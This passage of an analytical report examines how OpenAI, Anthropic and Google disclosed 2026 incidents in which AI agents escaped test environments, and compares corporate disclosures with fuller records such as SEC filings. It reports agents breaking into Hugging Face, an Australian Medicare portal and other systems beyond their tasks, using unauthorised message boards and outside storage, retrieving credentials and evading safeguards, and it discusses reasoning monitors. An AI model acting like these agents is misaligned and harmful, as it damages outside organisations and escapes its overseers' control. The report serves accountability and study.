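| Agents had used an account on another company's service to store material | Absent; added on 28 July | Yes, by 20 July |
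| The more capable of the two models was never meant for release | Called a "pre-release model"; corrected on 28 July | Almost certainly, since it concerned OpenAI's own plans |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Absent | Probably not; METR counted them later |

The most striking omission is the 5 July compromise. It involved the same test and internal service as the escape that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, although the agents used a different flaw the second time. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. Two weeks later, the company said publicly that it ran such tests in "a highly isolated environment", without mentioning that agents had recently taken control of part of it.

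OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know of the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Its own report also states that responders had identified the board eight days earlier. If both statements are accurate, the information never reached the people who needed it, and the people who wrote the 21 July post may not have had it either. That would clear them of paltering, but it would mean the company kept poor track of its own records. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the 5 July incident itself, because leaders did know about it.

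The post also probably led most readers to believe, wrongly, that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. After describing how the models reached Hugging Face's servers, it says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity in OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack, and it came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The sentence is defensible if taken literally, since OpenAI's staff did then trace the connection to the attack, and the post goes on to credit Hugging Face with stopping the intruders.

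OpenAI's update of 28 July also stated that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face, an assurance that was narrower than it looked. The August report revealed that a relative of Astra, the company's next major model, had taken part in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI said that this was a distinct model with different later training, and that it did not intend to release it. The July assurance remains true, but anyone who took it to mean that no model related to Astra had taken part in an intrusion was mistaken. The August report doesn't establish when OpenAI identified that model.

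Dubach defends the updates in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, arguing that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and what changed, whereas a silent change would be a failure. OpenAI deserves some credit for putting dated corrections above the original text and leaving the mistaken phrase "pre-release model" in place for comparison. But the date of a correction shows only when a company published it. OpenAI knew on 20 July about the outside account that agents had used for storage, and a reader of the 28 July update could easily have assumed this was a new finding.

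According to METR, OpenAI told security specialists in its Black Hat talk on 5 August that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. OpenAI released a video of the talk the next day, so this wasn't selective disclosure in the strict sense. But a member of the public who followed only OpenAI's written incident page would have learned about the message boards three weeks later.

### Who was at fault

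In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its public summary of the same date, it wrote that they "should have". Only the summary's wording admits a failure. The summary is also blunter elsewhere, conceding that the incident should never have happened and that weak escalation contributed to it, whereas the technical report describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

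The public summary contains a franker admission than the technical report but less evidence of what went wrong. The technical report includes the 27 June alert and the advice not to stop the test. The summary omits both, despite its long illustrated timeline, and so does the technical report's own table of key events. Only readers of the full report therefore learn that staff had a clear chance to stop the test two weeks before the attack.

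Specialists noticed that OpenAI's account had changed since July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found that the August report exposed significant gaps in monitoring and governance. In July, OpenAI's main lesson had been that safety must keep pace with advancing capabilities. This implies that the models had exceeded everyone's expectations, but the August chronology shows that ordinary alerts had worked and people had misjudged them.

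In both August documents, OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim may be true, but it is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is less surprising. And in June staff received an alert and let the test run, so a missing alert was not the problem then.

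### How independent the outside investigation was

METR and Redwood's report is the best check on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved. The researchers first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger one, chosen by a simple search. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to identify who had written each. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. With coverage that high, OpenAI would have had difficulty hiding the worst behaviour from them if it had wanted to.

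OpenAI nevertheless chose the dates, could redact anything that was not public, and had one of the seven questions added. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it relies on good relations with developers and had kept in mind the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The footnote is unusually candid. The findings are probably sound, but the wording may be gentler than the researchers would have chosen on their own.

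METR's review did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the security damage or OpenAI's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. The account of the missed warnings and the favourable claim about the new monitoring therefore both rely on OpenAI's own reporting.

Even careful investigators can lose a fact when they shorten an account. METR's full report gives the period that OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. In the short version, Greenblatt gives it as 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the 27 June alert and the 5 July compromise. OpenAI had included the earlier days in the scope but excluded its own response to them. Someone who read only the short version could reasonably think that OpenAI had kept the researchers from examining those days at all.

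### Two opposite criticisms of one post

OpenAI's critics complained both that it had downplayed a break-in and that it had used the break-in to advertise how powerful its models were. OpenAI's 21 July text gives some support to both complaints.

OpenAI arguably understated the incident. The headline of its post mentions a partnership and a security incident during model evaluation, but not that OpenAI's models had attacked its partner. The opening sentence of the original post describes an AI agent that compromised Hugging Face as something OpenAI expected to become more common, and the company identifies the agent as its own only in the next sentence. Sam Altman, its chief executive, used similar language on social media, writing of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". News outlets were plainer. Altman's words appear in an article titled *OpenAI says its AI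 model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

Other parts of the same text support the view that it was advertising. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving state-of-the-art capabilities, and described one of the models as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, its product at the time. It included a chart from the UK's AI Security Institute comparing models' cyber skills, and invited security teams to apply for access to its own models. OpenAI could have warned defenders without the chart or the invitation.

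OpenAI said it published early to help defenders understand what had happened and to give people an accurate sense of what models could now do. That reason holds up fairly well. The capabilities were real, and METR's findings suggest that the first post, if anything, understated the attack. Publishing quickly also mattered because Hugging Face had been looking for an unknown attacker, and its users had a right to know who it was. Early publication excuses gaps in what OpenAI had learned by 21 July, but not its failure to mention 5 July, which it could have done in one sentence.

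Both complaints can be fair because they concern different facts. The post conveyed the models' abilities much more vividly than the company's failures. This selective emphasis suits a developer that wants to impress customers and officials with its technology without making them doubt its management.

OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated, but only partially. OpenAI quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, and The Record reported that he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The same article noted that Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was still open, which OpenAI's post did not mention. Within days, Delangue was asking for the details of the hack to be released so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

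The accounts show that readers had grounds to revise their opinion of OpenAI, but none of this measures whether they did. Critics may have distrusted OpenAI already, and Delangue ran the company that was attacked while continuing to work with the one responsible. Measuring a change in trust would require ratings of OpenAI's honesty and competence from comparable groups before 21 July, after the first post and after 26 August. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the break-in from that of OpenAI's description of it.

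### Anthropic's explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The company presented these intrusions as closer to a failure of its test harness (the software that runs a model during a test) and its operations than to a failure of alignment, in which the model itself pursues something its developer does not want. Anthropic had already reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's account of a METR post written shortly after OpenAI's announcement.

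A harness failure implies a smaller fix than an alignment failure, so a developer has an interest in using that label, even when it is correct. But the Hugging Face case suggests that both explanations can be true. A faulty set-up explains how a model could reach a real network, but not why it carried on once there. OpenAI's agents worked on broken tasks with reduced safeguards, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment before joining in. Others saw the same message board and refused, one calling the activity "clearly unethical". Since agents in much the same conditions behaved differently, the conditions alone cannot account for what happened.

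Whether Anthropic's label, "operational failure", is accurate depends on what its models had reason to believe. The label is reasonable if a model mistook a real company's server for part of a simulation, but it leaves out the most important fact if the model saw signs that the server was real and continued anyway. An alignment assessment can test the July explanation only if it reports how often each of these happened and includes enough of the models' reasoning for outsiders to judge.

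## What governments and affected organisations were told in 2026

OpenAI warned Hugging Face one day after an alert led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When it found that another of its models had got into non-public parts of an Australian government website, it took at least 29 days to tell the agency that runs the site. The Australian case shows unusually clearly what a developer tells an affected organisation directly, because a minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials in Brussels before they told the public. Google confirmed intrusions by its model only after a newspaper asked.

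### The Medicare case by date

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figure, so it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and searched there. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which prints long extracts from the company's later apology.

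Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the documents in parliament on 23 November. Most of the table below comes from a timeline that Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, compiled from them. The timeline uses Australian time, which is probably why other accounts put the intrusion on 18 June, the date in California.

| Date | OpenAI | Australian officials |
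|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Its agent gets into the Medicare portal | Nobody notices |
| By 12 August | Its security team records the incident | |
| 1 September | Chief executive Sam Altman meets deputy prime minister Richard Marles | Marles later says that Altman did not mention it |
| 10 September | Emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Nobody reads the email that day |
| 11 September | | Security staff find it in a daily check |
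| 15 September | | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact "low" and take the portal offline |
| 16 September | Publishes six other incidents | The national signals intelligence agency contacts OpenAI's Australian team |
| 19 September | Holds several discussions with Services Australia | The prime minister's office learns of the case |
| 24 September | Issues its first public statement | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has announced the breach |
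| 29 September | Its public apology is in the news | |
| 6 October | Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon testifies to a parliamentary committee | |

The email came 84 days after the intrusion, by the Californian date. OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least the last 29 of those days, having found it while reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Those 29 days mattered because anyone else who came across the flaw could still have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had told it in August and it had acted as quickly, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner.

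The government lost some time too. The email sat unread for about 35 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the case for nine days. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age. OpenAI could probably have hidden the breach by sending nothing, and it deserves credit for finding and reporting it, even though it did so late.

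The tabled documents also correct an earlier account of the government's response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, gives 22 September as the date Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details. According to the documents, the two were already talking on 19 September.

### The choice of inbox

OpenAI had more direct ways to reach the Australian government. The prime minister's department (PM&C) released a May 2025 email about a meeting request on behalf of OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The industry department released a message headed "Confidential briefing" (DISR, 2026), in which OpenAI told an official it was about to announce an Australian office. The company attached a brief and asked whether the minister would like to comment.

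The comparison is slightly unfair, because government relations staff announce new offices while security staff report flaws, and inboxes like the one at Services Australia exist to receive such reports. But those inboxes are mainly for members of the public who have noticed a weakness. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* makes the same point, calling the inbox a legitimate route for an ordinary person but an odd one for a company reporting what its own model did.

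Altman's meeting with Marles is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's headline, *OpenAI Knew of Medicare Breach When Altman Met Australian Minister* (2026), is accurate about the company, whose security team had recorded the incident at least 20 days earlier, but that doesn't show that Altman himself knew. Either he withheld a fact that a senior minister would plainly have wanted to know, or OpenAI sent its chief executive to meet a government without checking whether any of its models had broken into that government's systems.

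OpenAI also told the agencies at different times: Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute heard last, on a day when Albanese's announcement was already news in Australia, although the agent had tried to get into its non-public data before turning to Medicare. OpenAI may have given this case the lowest priority because the attempts failed and the material its agents downloaded appeared to be public, but the institute's security staff would still have wanted to know about the attempts.

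### A "security vulnerability"

OpenAI began its email to Services Australia by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". It then explained that a model had found and used the flaw, recommended that the agency investigate it and work out a fix, and offered a briefing. OpenAI's public statement of late September described the same event quite differently.

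| | Email to Services Australia | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A vulnerability in the agency's server | Access that "should not have happened", with an apology |
| What the model did | Made the server carry out instructions, read parts of program files and settings, listed files, created one small test file | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, wrote files |
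| Credentials | No evidence of access | Retrieved |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | Not accessed |
| Remedy | The agency should investigate and fix the flaw | OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions and monitoring |

Most of these differences are in emphasis. In Entman's terms, the email frames the problem as a flaw in the server, so the obvious remedy is to repair it. The public statement frames the problem as a model that exceeded its instructions, which makes the developer responsible for the remedy. Both descriptions are accurate, and Services Australia did need to fix its server. But someone skimming a shared inbox for urgent messages could easily have taken the email for a routine bug report.

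The difference over credentials is more serious. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency needs to replace stolen credentials and check where else they work, so whether the model had taken any may have been the most useful single fact OpenAI could give.

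OpenAI may have learned more between the two statements. "Our review found no evidence" can be true even if the review hasn't yet covered the relevant material, but readers tend to take it as a finding about the event. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by stating what it had checked and by saying in the later statement that it was correcting the earlier one. The extracts that IT-Online published contain no such correction.

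By then, officials had already sent Gallagher a written submission, dated 18 September, that called the incident "low impact". It said nothing so far suggested that the agent had seen, changed or deleted any patient records, personal details, credentials or data. This was more reassuring than the email, in which OpenAI had admitted that the model read internal files and created one of its own. If "data" has its ordinary meaning, the minister received a milder account than her agency had, though the officials who wrote it may not have meant to soften anything.

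Six days later, the government's public tone had changed. Albanese had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that the credentials might explain the alarm. Politics may also explain some of it, because a minor technical breach becomes a national story when an AI agent causes it and the target is Medicare.

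Some security specialists thought the government had overstated the case. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the website directed its statistics service to an address that required no login. The agent might therefore have followed the site's own directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

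That was a reasonable doubt on 25 September, but OpenAI's later statement weakens it. An open address could explain how the agent reached the service, but visitors to an open address don't normally run commands on the server, retrieve credentials and leave files behind. Still, an affected organisation has its own reasons to choose its words. Calling the event a hack rather than the result of a "misconfigured website" draws attention to the intruder instead of Services Australia.

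### Six other incidents on 16 September

Six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published six other incidents and a new disclosure procedure. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the six as misaligned behaviour by AI agents and doesn't report that any of them involved a breach of an outside organisation. The six didn't include the Medicare intrusion, which did involve such a breach and which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks.

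A conscientious company might have left it out for good reasons. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and was still checking whether the agent had done anything else. OpenAI hadn't yet told the crime statistics bureau or the Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity on their sites, and either might have learned of it from the news. Services Australia would probably have objected too. On 18 September its security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. This was after OpenAI's publication, so it can't have influenced the decision, but it shows what the agency wanted.

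A critic would answer that OpenAI created most of these reasons itself. If it had told the agencies in August, the flaw could have been fixed and the case ready to publish by mid-September. Anyone who read about the six incidents could have concluded that OpenAI was now being open about its agents' misbehaviour, without learning that one of them had entered a government system. On 5 September, after researchers exposed an unreported episode on a German wiki, OpenAI had already said that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). A reader might have assumed from this that governments whose own websites were involved already knew.

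Both readings fit the dates. The tabled documents come from the government's side, so they can't establish who at OpenAI chose the six incidents or whether anyone there considered including Medicare. OpenAI was probably right to withhold the agency's name and the technical flaw on 16 September. But it could have added one sentence saying it had notified government bodies of further incidents and would publish them later. That would have endangered nobody, and readers would have known the list was incomplete.

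On 18 September an employee in Gallagher's office emailed McDonald a news report about OpenAI's new deadlines for publishing incidents and asked whether they applied to the Medicare case. The Australian government had not yet told anyone outside its own ranks about the breach, and the staff who knew feared that OpenAI would announce it first. They were also thinking about how their own handling would look. The next day someone in the office suggested consulting Australia's AI Safety Institute early the following week, because "we will get asked when they were advised".

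### Kwon's explanations

Kwon gave the parliamentary committee two explanations on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations and, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, that the company had treated the matter as a technical issue. He also accepted that OpenAI should have contacted government officials directly, according to *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a summary of the Guardian's report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

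OpenAI may have delayed the notice because it wanted more facts. The notice it sent after at least 29 days was five paragraphs long, and one of its central assurances, about credentials, didn't match OpenAI's later account. Waiting evidently hadn't made the notice reliable on the point where the agency most needed it to be. Kwon himself told the committee that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

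The technical explanation accounts for the choice of inbox better than it accounts for the delay. A security team that regards an intrusion as a software flaw would report it to the address for software flaws, but it would also want to report it quickly. The two explanations are compatible if OpenAI's security staff were collecting evidence while nobody responsible for government relations knew about the case. That would resemble the Hugging Face incident, in which warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

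A member of the committee asked Kwon whether OpenAI staff had used AI to write the email, and he answered that he didn't think so but would check. According to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, Guardian Australia later learned that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to choose words and format parts of it, and that people had reviewed the final text and sent it. Kwon had hedged his answer, so this doesn't show that he misled the committee. The legal team's involvement suggests that OpenAI saw the email as more than a technical notice, although companies often have lawyers check such messages routinely.

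### What the delay did to trust in Australia

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and separately called the manner of its notification "unacceptable". These objections help to separate the effects of the disclosure from those of the intrusion, which had also angered ministers. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee, and Marles both called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Their criticism is about the incident as a whole, so it is weaker evidence that late notice in particular made them lose confidence in OpenAI.

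The government set up a taskforce to investigate, and considered whether to refer the matter to the police and make reporting of such incidents compulsory. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a reporting requirement. It also promised a taskforce of independent local experts, which would propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. Australian governments and businesses would get free credits from its cyber defence fund. Kwon spoke of having to "rebuild trust with the Australian people".

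Nobody has measured the effect on credibility. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The survey covered AI in general and took place in August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach, so it might serve at most as a baseline. The newspaper also noted that Altman had declined to appear and that Kwon took no questions from reporters before his testimony. It concluded that the public might hear only a succession of apologies until the companies could secure their technology and handle breaches reliably.

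Anthropic drew a contrast at the same hearing. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems. He added that if it ever found any, it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had no Australian case to test this promise against, so it was easy to make, but it gives officials a standard to hold the company to later.

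OpenAI's conduct also changed. Kwon told the committee that, the week before, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. This was probably the intrusion into the state's Fire History service, which OpenAI later added to its public account, according to TechRadar. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more cases. The number of notices may help explain why one might resemble a form letter, but it also gave OpenAI good reason to establish a proper procedure for sending them.

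### Early briefings and later requests in Brussels

The European Commission heard about the July incidents much sooner. On 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". The Indian Express reports that the companies were to provide more information and that the Commission had left open whether to follow up formally. Another official cited the incidents as evidence that developers need to monitor their models. Neither official is quoted as criticising the companies for delay.

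The Commission was a regulator about to gain powers over these companies, while Services Australia was an affected organisation without any. The cases also differed in other ways. In July OpenAI was about to announce the Hugging Face incident publicly and already had staff working on it full time, while the Medicare case emerged from a large review of old records. A cynical reader could still conclude that OpenAI gives early notice to bodies that can punish it, but OpenAI also warned Hugging Face, which had no regulatory power, within a day.

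The Commission received early notice, but by mid-October it had judged the companies' voluntary information insufficient and asked both for details about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of model use, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A prompt private briefing can still leave out what a regulator needs, especially if it takes place before the developer finishes its own investigation. The Commission may also have wanted answers to questions that went well beyond the incidents.

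Sources disagree about what to call this step. Fischer and Presta write that the EU's AI Office "opened an investigation". Hardwareluxx reports only requests for information. It adds that the Commission may make such requests informally or by formal decision, that the legal form of these requests was not public, and that nobody had established a breach of the AI Act. Both accounts rely on the same Euronews report, so they seem to describe the same event. "Investigation" is a fair word for a regulator using its powers to find out what happened, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean formal proceedings over a suspected violation.

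American legislators, who had to write letters to get answers, were also dissatisfied. In a letter published by his office, Representative Casar told OpenAI that its reply of 31 August was "insufficient". He had asked for the agents' logs, but the company had referred him to its conference talk, its blog post and the outside researchers' report. Referring everyone to the same public sources keeps the accounts consistent, but it gave Casar only information that was already public.

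In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal objected to what OpenAI had left out (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He wrote that new evidence, which outsiders had found, pointed to a more sprawling effort by agents to evade safeguards than the company had "previously disclosed". He couldn't have known that OpenAI was also withholding the Medicare case, which became public two weeks later.

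### Google's confirmation

Less is known about Google's case than the others. Fischer and Presta report that nearly two months passed before Google confirmed to *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini had intruded into three companies. An outside laboratory had run the test, which may have made it unclear who should announce the intrusions.

In August, OpenAI answered a similar question differently by publishing a post about incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during tests run by Irregular, a security testing company, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI linked to the institute's account, so it can't have expected the matter to stay private. Even so, the post shows that a developer can report an incident that happened in someone else's test.

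Google's confirmation to a journalist is weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted disclosure would have been. It shows that Google was unwilling to deny the intrusions, but not that it would otherwise have mentioned them, and readers may reasonably wonder about incidents that no journalist has heard of. How much the two-month delay should count against Google depends largely on whether the three companies already knew about the intrusions. If someone had warned them promptly, the delay mainly kept information from the public and other developers. If they first learned of the intrusions from the newspaper, Google treated them worse than OpenAI treated Services Australia.

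## Measured gaps between filings, safety policies and the record

The public can read OpenAI's email to Services Australia only because a minister tabled it in parliament. Researchers who want to know how often companies omit facts need a method that doesn't depend on such releases. They usually find a fuller record than the one the audience received, compare the two item by item, and count the differences.

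In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. Drug companies had to register trials with the FDA if they wanted to use the results to win approval, so its files included trials that journals hadn't published. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive, and only three were published as the FDA had judged them. Doctors who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing results or journals had rejected them.

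In 2017 Supran and Oreskes compared what ExxonMobil had told different audiences about climate change, using 187 documents from 1977 to 2014. By their count, 83% of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. The company also ran advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like newspaper opinion pieces. Only 12% of these acknowledged it, and 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public. They had better grounds for blaming the company than Turner and colleagues would have had, because a company chooses the words of its own advertisements.

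Nobody keeps a register of AI incidents as complete as the FDA's register of trials. Researchers studying what investors learn have therefore used public incident databases as the fuller record, while researchers studying safety frameworks have used the frameworks' earlier versions.

### Incidents in securities filings

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later in the AI Incident Database as it stood on 27 July 2026. Of these, 307 involved one of 21 companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For each incident, they searched the company's annual and quarterly reports for the following 12 months, along with its current reports, which companies file when something important happens. They then classified the incident by the most specific passage they found.

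| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a clear description of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Investors who read these filings would have seen plenty about the risks of AI but almost nothing about events that had already happened. The general language was often only loosely related to the incident, and just 84 of the 278 passages matched both the technology and the harm. For example, a warning about chatbots and privacy would have counted as general language for an incident in which a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, because both involved chatbots.

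The SEC had asked for more than this. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the agency expected companies to disclose AI risks specific to their own business and to support their claims about AI with evidence. Former SEC chair Gary Gensler had repeatedly warned against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI.

The incidents that companies disclosed to investors had mostly cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors made two of the four specific disclosures, both about its self-driving car unit Cruise, and reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment. The fourth concerned a lawsuit against Meta. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57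 errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure or to one about legal consequences.

Chincholikar and Chawla couldn't establish whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than limited ones. Filings mentioned two of 42 severe incidents in some specific form, compared with four of 215 limited ones. With so few cases, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if companies had disclosed at least about 13% of severe incidents.

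The main result is more reliable. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed undisclosed and found no disclosure they had overlooked. Given the sample size, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of such incidents, but even then companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten. The legal category is less reliable, since a second coder classified all three of its incidents differently, and a later review moved one of them into the first group.

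The study covers only these three kinds of filing, so an incident that a company explained at length on its blog or on a call with investors, but not in a filing, counts as undisclosed. The sample is also narrow, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The researchers had to exclude 243 incidents at private companies, a category that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

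### Kinds of harm that filings leave out

A company that doesn't mention an incident may still have warned investors that something like it could happen. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested for such warnings. They sorted 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and afterwards.

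In 950 of these cases, or half, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. In 845 the risk was in the filings both before and after, in 99 it appeared only afterwards, and in seven it had disappeared by the next filing. The filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, already contained a matching warning when the chatbot Gemini told a student to die in November 2024. They contained no matching warning when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80% the same month, and neither did the next annual report.

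Companies warned of some kinds of harm far more often than others. They had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for 67% of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or proved vulnerable to attack, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media or the concentration of power. The same gap appeared within individual companies. Microsoft had disclosed the risk for 60% of its system failures and none of its social system harms, and Meta for 61% and 4%.

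The size of this contrast depends on how closely a warning has to match. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with two looser rules.

| What counted as a matching warning | System failures with no match | Social system harms with no match |
|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk in the same one of seven broad domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI at all | 20% | 33% |

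They had good reason to prefer the strict rule, because under the looser one a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers would count as a warning about harm to a country's press. But the 2% figure depends a good deal on that choice. It is safer to conclude that companies warn about social harms less often, whichever rule is used.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The timing suggests that companies added warnings about AI because the whole market had started paying attention to it, rather than because they had learned from their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, and 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

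In 88% of the cases where a company's filings covered a risk both before and after an incident, the company left the passage unchanged or made changes that added nothing about that type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%, close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found.

Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to classify both the incidents and the filings. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The loose matching is a more important limitation. In a check of 94 supposed matches, about 40% to 45% relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, or about a different system. A stricter test of the wording would therefore leave more than half of the incidents without a matching disclosure.

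### Why a gap doesn't prove concealment

Companies write filings for investors, and US law requires them to disclose material risks. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

Suppose an incident has a 5% chance of costing its developer $200 million, for an expected cost of $10 million. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a year, and most of its investors would want to know. For a company that takes in $100 billion, it is 0.01%. The harm to people is the same in both cases, but only the smaller company's investors have much reason to care. Courts don't apply a formula like this, but the example shows why very large companies can leave many incidents out of their filings without breaking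 any rule.

Company size may explain some of the low disclosure figures. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may not be material to a company that large, especially if AI isn't its main business.

Materiality also helps to explain why companies so rarely disclose social harms. Someone whose privacy a company has violated may be able to sue, complain to a regulator or take their business elsewhere, all of which can cost the company money. Disinformation harms the public at large, so a particular person seldom has a claim. The same explanation fits fraud, where 42% of incidents had no matching disclosure. In most fraud incidents, other people had misused a company's AI, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, partly because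 US law shields platforms from most liability for what others post.

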